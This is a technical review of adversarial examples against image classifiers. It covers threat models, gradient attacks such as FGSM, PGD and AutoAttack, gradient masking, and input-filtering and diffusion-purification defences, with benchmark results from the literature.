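# Defending neural networks against adversarial examples: input smoothing, filtering, adversarial training and robust architecture

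## Adversarial examples and how a defence is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy, Battista Biggio and their co-authors described the effect in two papers in 2013, and researchers have since produced adversarial examples for malware detectors, ad blockers and voice assistants. In all these cases, the attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. Corrupting the training data is a different attack, called data poisoning, and has different remedies.

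Most of the many proposed defences against adversarial examples have failed. Researchers also disagree about whether a defence should clean the input, change the training data, change the network's design, or rely on a mathematical proof. Comparing defences requires some agreement on what the attacker may do and how to measure the damage.

### Why small changes are enough

A simple classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and picks one of two classes according to whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose the input is an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In this example, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can move each number by at most ε = 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

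If η is the attacker's change, the new score is w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η. To push the score up, the attacker moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. One such move adds only 0.0003. But all 3,072 moves push the same way, and the total is

ε × Σ|wᵢ| = 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.46 and is assigned to the other class. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. This factor grows with the size of the image and is about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

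Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the score changes by εmn, so the total effect grows with n even though the limit on each pixel, ε, stays fixed. They also argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make the networks easy to train.

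Extending this argument to deep networks is less certain than the arithmetic for the linear case. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lay in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a rival explanation, in which the boundary between classes is tilted and lies close to the data. The linear case proves that high dimension is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that near-linearity produces them in a deep network. A defence that relies on one explanation is therefore open to the same doubt as the explanation.

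### What the attacker may do

No defence can work if the attacker can change the input without limit, since they could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A threat model therefore specifies the attacker's goal, how large a change is allowed, how that change is measured, and what the attacker knows. Most tests of defences use untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

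Most work measures the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value in the image, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over the whole image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, set the limits that most later work uses. These are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

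Each CIFAR-10 limit allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. That ℓ2 limit, however, allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. In the linear example, the ℓ2 attacker can move the score by at most 0.28, compared with 0.96 for the ℓ∞ attacker.

Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to either norm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that these threat models are highly limited, but argue that a model which fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

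Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, meaning how the output responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker can only query the model for its outputs or build adversarial examples on another model, and these often transfer to the target. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should assume an attacker who knows exactly how it works, following the rule in cryptography that security may depend on a secret key but not on a secret algorithm. The score depends a good deal on which kind of attacker is used. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 46% accuracy for its CIFAR-10 network against a white-box attack and 64% against a black-box one.

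### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, carries the linear trick over to a network. In place of the weights it uses the gradient of the loss L, the quantity that training drives down and that is large when the network is wrong:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The attack needs only one gradient computation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the large budget of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Another network, trained on images with random noise of ±0.25 added, still misclassified 86.2%. As the arithmetic above suggests, training on random noise does little to prepare a network for a change in the worst direction.

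FGSM takes one big step and trusts the gradient at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π pulls the image back inside the budget after each step. For an ℓ∞ limit, Π clips each value to within ε of the original. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a tester may restart it several times.

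Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used stronger attacks to lower that network's accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while other defences fared much worse.

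Those stronger tools are AutoAttack, now the standard test. It has four parts, and each one runs only on the images that the parts before it failed to break:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, checks its progress at intervals, and halves the step and returns to the best point so far when too few steps have raised the loss.
- APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw class scores. DLR takes the gap between the correct class and its best rival and divides it by the gap between the first and third highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing. The standard version aims at nine likely wrong classes in turn.
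- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The attack succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search. It uses the model's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

For models with built-in randomness, Croce and Hein left out FAB and averaged each gradient over 20 computations. Papers usually label such a run AutoAttack-rand.

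### Two accuracies, one of them an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Papers report both because a model can be stable without being useful, for example by giving every image the same label.

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, an undefended network tested by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* classified 82.17% of clean images correctly and 0.31% under AutoAttack-rand. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the results of the 98 defended models on the leaderboard for the same setting and found 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust, so changes that a person would barely see still make it misclassify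 almost a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. The space of allowed changes is enormous, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. In practice, a tester runs an attack on the test images and counts those the network still classifies correctly. The attack may have missed changes that would fool the network on some of these images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

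Habibi and colleagues' defence scored 76.63% accuracy under AutoAttack-rand. When they attacked it with adversarial examples built on an unrelated network, accuracy fell to 70.59%. Its true accuracy under attack is therefore at most 70.59%, and they say stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It guarantees that no change below a computed size alters the prediction for a given image, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a guarantee at the chosen budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under AutoAttack can never fall below certified accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack for an MNIST network with a proven minimum of 93.32%, a gap of only 0.64 percentage points. The gap is usually much wider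 on harder images, and most arguments about defences concern where in that gap the true robust accuracy lies.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence causes gradient masking when it makes the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. This can happen without changing any of the model's decisions. When a network's raw scores are very large, the probability it assigns to the correct class rounds to exactly 1, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model like this. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no labels, made ordinary PGD work again.

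Their results for three other CIFAR-10 models show how to spot the problem. Carmon and colleagues used adversarial training (training on attacked images) with extra data. Pang and colleagues' network scored close to its clean accuracy under one attack and zero under another. Xiao and colleagues built a network whose activations jump at the smallest change in input, to deny an attacker useful gradients.

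| Accuracy (%), ℓ∞, ε ≈ 8/255 | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The first row shows the expected pattern, in which the white-box attacks roughly agree and Square Attack, which has less information, does worse. In the last row Square Attack beats all three gradient-based attacks, which shouldn't happen when the gradients are useful. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this as a warning sign of gradient masking, along with one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks that still fail with an unlimited budget. They examined nine defences from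 a single 2018 conference, found that seven depended on masking, and broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses the same check, reporting that the full AutoAttack found nothing on its models beyond what APGD had found, and interprets this as consistent with no masking.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. If the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker substitutes a similar step that has one (BPDA), and if it includes randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EoT). Defenders are supposed to try adaptive attacks on their own work before publishing, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known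 techniques to circumvent all thirteen published defences they examined, though almost all of these had come with an adaptive evaluation. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

Although AutoAttack is automated, Croce and Hein present it only as a minimum test that any new defence should pass. The leaderboard built on it also excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks can't be relied on for such models. This excludes many input-cleaning defences and the randomised network of Habibi and colleagues. Their scores come from other protocols, so a ranking that mixes them with leaderboard scores means little. Evaluation is unsettled even for adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026) still classes reliable evaluation as contested, and cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established version of adversarial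 training, masks gradients under certain training settings.

### Four places for a defence

The oldest idea is to repair the image before the classifier sees it. Input filtering applies a step g before the network f, so the system computes f(g(x)), and the classifier itself can stay unchanged. The filter should remove the perturbation while keeping g(x) close to x. Guo and colleagues argued in 2018 for filtering with image transformations. In 2022, Nie and colleagues argued for using a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images, in a version of filtering called purification.

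Goodfellow and colleagues, and later Mądry and colleagues, defended networks by attacking them during training and teaching them the correct labels for the attacked images. All 186 models that Bunzel compares across four threat models use this approach.

Habibi and colleagues want neither, arguing that robustness can come from a network's structure and ordinary training. Their network uses units that behave like coupled oscillators and pull one another back into step after a disturbance. They object mainly to how much computation the alternatives need.

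The remaining camp does not trust scores from attacks at all and wants a certificate, meaning a proof of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made the best-known case for this in 2019 with a method called randomised smoothing. Carlini and colleagues, who have broken many defences, also prefer a proof where one is available, though they caution that it covers only the images someone has checked.

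"Smoothing" can refer to either blurring or randomised smoothing. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and the classifier labels the single blurred image. In the linear example, this cancels much of the attack where neighbouring weights have opposite signs but has little effect where their signs match. Blurring provides no guarantee. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, has the classifier label every copy, and returns the majority answer. A small change to the original image can shift the vote shares by only a limited amount, so a large enough majority yields a certificate.

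## The case for cleaning the input: filters and purifiers

An adversarial perturbation looks like fine-grained noise when magnified enough for a person to see. Neighbouring pixels change in different directions, and the pattern shows no recognisable object. A cat in a photograph is still plainly visible after the perturbation is added. Proponents of input filtering therefore want to remove the noise before classification and leave the classifier unchanged.

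Measurements give this picture some support. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) split clean and attacked images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a sky brightening towards the horizon, and high frequencies carry differences between one pixel and the next. Across several models, attacks and limits on perturbation size, the damage tended to grow with frequency. Images also contain more detail than people usually need to recognise them. People can easily recognise most black-and-white photographs, yet a standard colour pixel can take about 16 million values. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue that attackers can exploit this surplus detail and that a filter can remove it.

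Advocates of input cleaning also point out that a filter requires no retraining, which matters to anyone who downloaded a classifier and can't rebuild it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, call such defences model-agnostic, since the same filter can work with any classifier and requires no assumptions about the attack. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, contrast this with adversarial training, which takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and needs repeating when a new kind of attack appears. Simple filters do require little computation, but this is much less true of the diffusion models that now lead this approach.

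### Averaging neighbouring pixels

A three-pixel mean filter replaces each value in a row with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If an attacker adds +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε along the row, a pixel that received +ε has two neighbours that received −ε. The filtered perturbation at that pixel is (−ε + ε − ε)/3 = −ε/3, which is a third of the original size with the sign reversed. If the attacker adds +ε to every pixel, the filtered perturbation is (ε + ε + ε)/3 = ε, the same as before filtering.

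No choice of weights lets a filter remove a uniform change in brightness, because the filter must leave a flat grey wall unchanged, whatever its shade. Filtering therefore works only when the attacker's perturbation varies sharply from pixel to pixel.

Gaussian blur gives nearer pixels more weight. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, it removes the alternating pattern completely. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its window, which removes an isolated odd pixel and keeps a straight edge sharp. It fails on the alternating pattern because the middle value of −ε, +ε, −ε is −ε, so the perturbation stays at full size with its signs swapped.

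Both kinds of averaging also smear the boundary between an object and its background. The bilateral filter avoids this by weighting each neighbour for similar brightness as well as for distance:

B(p) = (1/W) Σ_q exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ_s²) · exp(−(I(p) − I(q))² / 2σ_r²) · I(q)

Here I(q) is the brightness at pixel q, the sum runs over the pixels q around p, and dividing by W, the sum of all the weights, normalises the average. The spatial width σ_s sets how far the filter reaches, and the range width σ_r sets how much two pixels may differ in brightness and still be averaged together. With σ_r = 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the second factor across an edge from 0.2 to 0.8 is exp(−18), or practically zero, so the filter barely mixes pixels from opposite sides of the edge. If two pixels differ only because the attacker raised one by 8/255 and lowered the other by 8/255, the factor is 0.82,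 so the filter still averages them together.

The table compares the four filters on a row of pixels, with ε = 8/255. The first three columns show what remains of a perturbation on a flat background. For the bilateral filter, σ_r is 0.1 and σ_s is large enough to count all three pixels equally.

| Three-pixel filter | Alternating +ε, −ε | Uniform +ε | One pixel changed by ε | Edge 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
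| Mean | one third | unchanged | spread over three pixels, ε/3 each | 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 |
| Gaussian (¼, ½, ¼) | removed | unchanged | ε/2, with ε/4 on each side | 0, ¼, ¾, 1 |
| Median | full size, signs swapped | unchanged | removed | unchanged |
| Bilateral | about a quarter | unchanged | spread over three pixels, about ε/3 each | unchanged |

The bilateral filter is the only one of the four that both weakens the alternating pattern and keeps the edge. Some defenders add random noise before applying it. But the filter also preserves any sharp difference the attacker creates. If an attacker uses an entire ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to change a single pixel value, the bilateral filter treats that pixel as an edge and leaves it in place, whereas a median filter would remove it.

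### Rounding, compressing and rebuilding the image

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to a coarser scale. For i bits, the filter multiplies the value by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number, then divides by 2^i − 1. Using one bit turns a grey image into pure black and white. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white and an attacker has to move a value past 0.5 to have any effect.

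Rounding pixel values to fewer bits works less well for colour photographs. With four bits, the permitted values are 17/255 apart. A change of 8/255 leaves many pixels rounded to the same value but pushes others over a rounding threshold, so they jump by the full 17/255. If pixel values are spread evenly between the thresholds, about 8 in 17 of them jump, and the average change is still 8/255.

JPEG compression works on frequencies. The encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table, which is larger for finer patterns, and rounds the result. Faint fine detail rounds to zero and is missing from the decoded image. A perturbation survives if it is strong enough in some pattern to change the rounded value.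 Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which even very heavy compression, at quality 10 out of 100, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255.

Guo and colleagues went further and rebuilt the image. Their total-variation method keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for the simplest image z that agrees with them, by minimising

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

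The mask M is 1 for the values the method keeps and 0 for the rest. TV(z), the total variation, sums the differences between adjacent rows and adjacent columns, and λ sets its weight in the objective. Along a single flat row of 32 pixels, an alternating perturbation of 8/255 adds 31 × 16/255 ≈ 1.9 to the total variation, nearly as much as two edges from black to white, so flattening it lowers the objective substantially. A uniform shift adds nothing to the total variation, so this method lets it through as well.

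Image quilting replaces every pixel of the incoming image with pixels from clean photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from such photographs. For each part of the incoming image, the method picks one of the ten most similar patches at random, then joins the chosen patches along cuts that hide the seams. The attacker keeps some influence over the result because the attacked image still determines which patches are most similar.

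### The early results

Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with each attack and counted how many the network classified correctly after filtering. The basic iterative method (BIM) is close to PGD without a random start. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attacks search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and the ℓ0 version keeps the number of altered pixels small. Non-local means, also in the table, is a filter that averages each patch with similar patches from a wide area of the image.

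| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | BIM | CW, ℓ∞ | CW, ℓ2 | CW, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.84 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit colour | 93.11 | 21 | 29 | 69 | 84 | 7 |
| Non-local means | 91.18 | 27 | 46 | 80 | 84 | 11 |
| 2 × 2 median | 89.29 | 38 | 56 | 84 | 87 | 88 |

The last column fits well with how the attack and the defenses work. The ℓ0 attack changes about 2% of the pixels by large amounts. A median filter discards such pixels, while the other two mostly keep them. The weak results are against FGSM and BIM, whose changes reached only about 4/255 and 2/255, well below the usual 8/255.

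All these attackers targeted the unfiltered network without knowing about the filter. Adversarial examples made that way are fragile. Dai and colleagues found that simply converting attacked ImageNet images back to whole-number pixel values, after the usual normalisation, restored accuracy to about 38%. They suggest that the examples lie so close to the boundary between classes that almost any disturbance can move them back across it. A filter tested on such examples may therefore appear to remove the attack when it has only disturbed the image slightly.

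Guo and colleagues reported early results on ImageNet, using a network that was 76% accurate on clean images. The attackers knew the network's weights but not the filter. Filtering the input to an ordinary network with total-variation minimisation or quilting gave 30–40% accuracy under attack. Averaging the predictions over 30 random crops gave 40–60%.

Retraining the network on filtered images sharply raised its accuracy on adversarial examples built for the original network. Quilting then resisted 80–90% of the attacks. When the attacker had the retrained network's weights but still did not know the filter, the best defences classified up to half of the adversarial images correctly. The paper's main claim was that its best defence eliminated 60% of attacks when the attacker had these weights and 90% when the attacker did not. These defences required retraining, so they lost the advantage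 of leaving the classifier unchanged.

At the time, filtering looked much more effective than adversarial training against DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest class boundary. A combination of cropping, total variation and quilting reached 51.51% accuracy, compared with 1.84% for an adversarially trained network. However, that network had trained only on one-step FGSM examples, and it beat every filter against FGSM itself.

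Guo and colleagues did not expect median filtering to remain effective, because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They argued that a good filter should be random and non-differentiable. Athalye and colleagues soon broke their defences, which were among seven defences that relied on gradient masking.

### Refusing the input

Filters can also help detect adversarial examples. Feature squeezing, a method by Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on the original image and on one or more filtered copies, then compares the class probabilities. Mild filtering should barely change the probabilities for an unmodified image, but it may undo an adversarial attack and change them a great deal. The system rejects the input if the difference exceeds a threshold and returns a prediction otherwise.

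Using the filter as an alarm lets the defender choose a harsher one. The 2 × 2 median filter lowers clean accuracy by more than five points when its output goes straight to the classifier. When it serves as an alarm, the only harm to honest users is an occasional false refusal. A refusal is also useful because a drone can respond by returning to base, and the operator of an online service can use it to spot someone probing for weaknesses.

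Comparing the two predictions also helps detect an attack that exploits plain filtering. Against a one-bit filter, an attacker can submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51. Rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. The classifier's predictions for the grey image and the rounded picture would differ sharply, so the comparison should flag the input.

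Xu and colleagues combined several filters and detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of legitimate images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives similar detection rates for Carlini/Wagner attacks alone, at 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector.

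Even at the published rates, most of the CIFAR-10 detector's rejections would be false alarms when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, the detector would catch an average of 0.85 attacks per thousand inputs and wrongly reject about 50 clean inputs. Only about one rejection in sixty would be a real attack.

### Purification with a diffusion model

Filters with fixed rules cannot distinguish a cat's whiskers from an attacker's noise. Purification instead filters the image with a generative model, which has learned from clean images what whiskers usually look like. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the standard diffusion-based method.

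DiffPure first adds random noise to the attacked image x_adv:

x(t\*) = √α · x_adv + √(1 − α) · z

Each entry of z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The stopping time t\*, between 0 and 1, determines α. A later stopping time gives a smaller α and more noise. With the usual noise schedule, t\* = 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.90. The noise at each pixel is then about five times as large as a perturbation of 8/255, but a person can still recognise the picture.

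The model then removes noise in many small steps, running time backwards from t\* to 0:

dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2 s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

The schedule β(t) sets how fast the forward process adds noise. The neural network s estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Time runs backwards, so dt is negative and cancels the minus sign. Each step therefore moves the image towards more probable images, scales it up slightly, and adds a little fresh noise through dw. An ordinary classifier then labels the final image.

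Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to the distribution of clean ones. As t\* grows, the attacker's pattern gets lost in the noise, but so do the features that identify the object. Pei and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet with PGD at 4/255:

| Stopping time t\* | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96 | 40.63 |
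| 0.3 | 72.85 | 48.24 |
| 0.4 | 61.71 | 41.67 |

DiffPure achieved 89.02% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.64% under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and gradients averaged over 20 random draws. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. Nie and colleagues did not train the purifier or the classifier against any attack, so they could claim protection from unforeseen threats and use the same purifier with several kinds of network. They measured robust accuracy on 512 images because the attack takes so much computation. They acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use and that diffusion models are sensitive to changes in colour.

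In one of their own control experiments, they replaced the random denoising steps with an equivalent process that adds no fresh noise. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. This raises doubt about whether purification works by restoring the clean picture, because if it did, removing the randomness should not have mattered so much.

### Purified images end up farther from the original

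Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and compared them with the originals before and after purification. The average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any single value rose from 0.031 to 0.316. A standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, with other attacks and denoising methods, and with plain random noise in place of an attack.

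This finding contradicts the usual description of purification but is consistent with the theorems. Nie and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between the purified and clean images. That bound starts at the size of the perturbation and grows with t\*, so it doesn't guarantee that purification brings the image closer to the clean one.

Purification still helps, and Liu and Wei explain why by separating two sources of variation. When they purified the same image repeatedly with fresh random noise, the results scattered widely, at a typical distance of 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the random noise and purified many slightly different versions of the image, a cloud of inputs with a radius of 1.00 shrank to a radius of 0.24. Each draw of noise moves the image to a new place, but it moves all the neighbouring images to almost the same place, so the attacker's change shrinks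 along with every other small difference.

They call the amount of shrinkage the compression rate:

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Here f is the purifier with its random draw fixed, and η is a small change to the image x. A rate of 0.23 means that the purifier shrinks the attacker's change to about a quarter of its size, but it also alters the underlying image. The purifier helps if the classifier still recognises the altered image and the remaining change is too small to push it across a class boundary.

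The table lists Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 results for three versions of the purifier, from the weakest average compression to the strongest. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD at 8/255 with the random draw fixed. DDPM is the standard random process, "reverse only" skips adding noise at the start, and DDIM denoises without randomness. More steps mean stronger purification, and 100 steps correspond to t\* = 0.1.

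| Compression rate | Robust accuracy (%) | Purifier | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.641 | 0.1 | DDIM | 10 |
| 0.552 | 0.1 | DDPM | 10 |
| 0.499 | 0.4 | DDIM | 20 |
| 0.461 | 0.6 | Reverse only | 10 |
| 0.420 | 1.0 | DDPM | 20 |
| 0.364 | 2.2 | DDIM | 50 |
| 0.355 | 3.5 | Reverse only | 20 |
| 0.299 | 8.6 | DDPM | 50 |
| 0.281 | 10.9 | DDIM | 100 |
| 0.248 | 18.5 | Reverse only | 50 |
| 0.241 | 15.6 | DDIM | 150 |
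| 0.231 | 23.7 | DDPM | 100 |
| 0.201 | 35.3 | DDPM | 150 |
| 0.195 | 34.9 | Reverse only | 100 |
| 0.177 | 43.0 | Reverse only | 150 |

Robust accuracy depends mainly on the rate and much less on which method produced it. Three purifiers with rates between 0.23 and 0.25 have robust accuracies between 16% and 24%. Accuracy barely changes until the rate falls below about 0.3, then climbs steeply as the rate falls further.

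Liu and Wei attribute the steep climb to the classifier. Each image has a smallest change that fools it, and for most images this threshold lies in a fairly narrow range. Once compression brings the attacker's change below that range, many images become safe together. Using only the compression rate and the thresholds, they predicted robust accuracies at 100 steps of 26.0% for DDPM (measured 23.7%), 40.9% for reverse only (measured 34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%). Two of the three predictions are too high, possibly because the rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker can look for directions that shrink less.

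The shrinkage comes from the score. In a simple model of normally distributed images, a step of size h multiplies a change by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the images' variance in the direction of the change. Changes therefore shrink less in directions where real images vary more. Blurring has the same limitation in a cruder form. A 3 × 3 mean filter has a compression rate of one third for independent random noise, but a rate of 1 for a uniform change of brightness.

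*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mapping how purifiers respond to local changes. The purifiers seldom restored a region and more often smoothed the perturbation into a consistent direction.

Under the compression account, purification provides much less robustness than DiffPure's 2022 score of 70.64% suggested. In Liu and Wei's tests, a DDPM purifier scored 71.9% when the attack and the test used different random draws, but 23.7% when the draw was fixed. DiffPure itself has also scored far below 70.64% in other re-evaluations.

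### Newer purifiers

Recent designs mostly try to remove more of the perturbation without losing the object. Pei and colleagues base theirs on their frequency measurements. At each denoising step, they copy the strengths of the low frequencies from the attacked image, because the attack changes these little, and let the model regenerate the high frequencies. They keep the positions of the low-frequency waves within a tolerance of those in the attacked image, rather than copying them exactly, because the attack slightly affects those too. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave 92.19% clean accuracy, 77.35% under AutoAttack and 59.39% under PGD with averaged gradients.

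Dai and colleagues blur the image with a small mean filter, then restore detail in only 15 steps with a diffusion model built to enlarge low-resolution pictures. Without any retraining, the system reached 92.54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.86% under PGD with averaged gradients at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

The robust accuracy figure needs caution because their attack computed gradients through the diffusion model but skipped the blur, even though a mean filter has a usable gradient. They also report 81.24% under BPDA, an attack that replaces a step that is difficult to differentiate with a simpler one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG, which barely change an image, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which change it substantially.

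Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add far more noise than DiffPure and steer the picture back towards the input to keep it from drifting away. Steering too close would rebuild the attack, so they aim for a random point in a ring around the input, within a set range of distances. They also switch the steering off before the last steps, because robust accuracy fell to nearly zero when they left it on to the end.

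On ImageNet, NADD reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.23% on clean images. It took 1.08 seconds per image on a high-end H100 processor, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 for the previous best purifier, but it is still much slower than a simple blur.

NADD's CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on the choice of attack. At 8/255, it scored 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD with averaged gradients. For the adversarially trained networks in the same comparison, AutoAttack gives the lower scores, between 61% and 63%. NADD's lowest score is therefore slightly below theirs, although its AutoAttack score is well above them.

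A purifier's results can vary widely with the setting. *PurSAMERE* (2026) adjusts the image to reduce its expected reconstruction error, and favours solutions where the error also stays low nearby. On CIFAR-10, its strongest setting had 85.68% clean accuracy and 69.08% accuracy under a BPDA attack in which randomness did not protect the defence. A DDPM purifier had 16.8% under the same conditions. A milder setting of PurSAMERE raised clean accuracy to 91.18% but cut robust accuracy to 48.17%.

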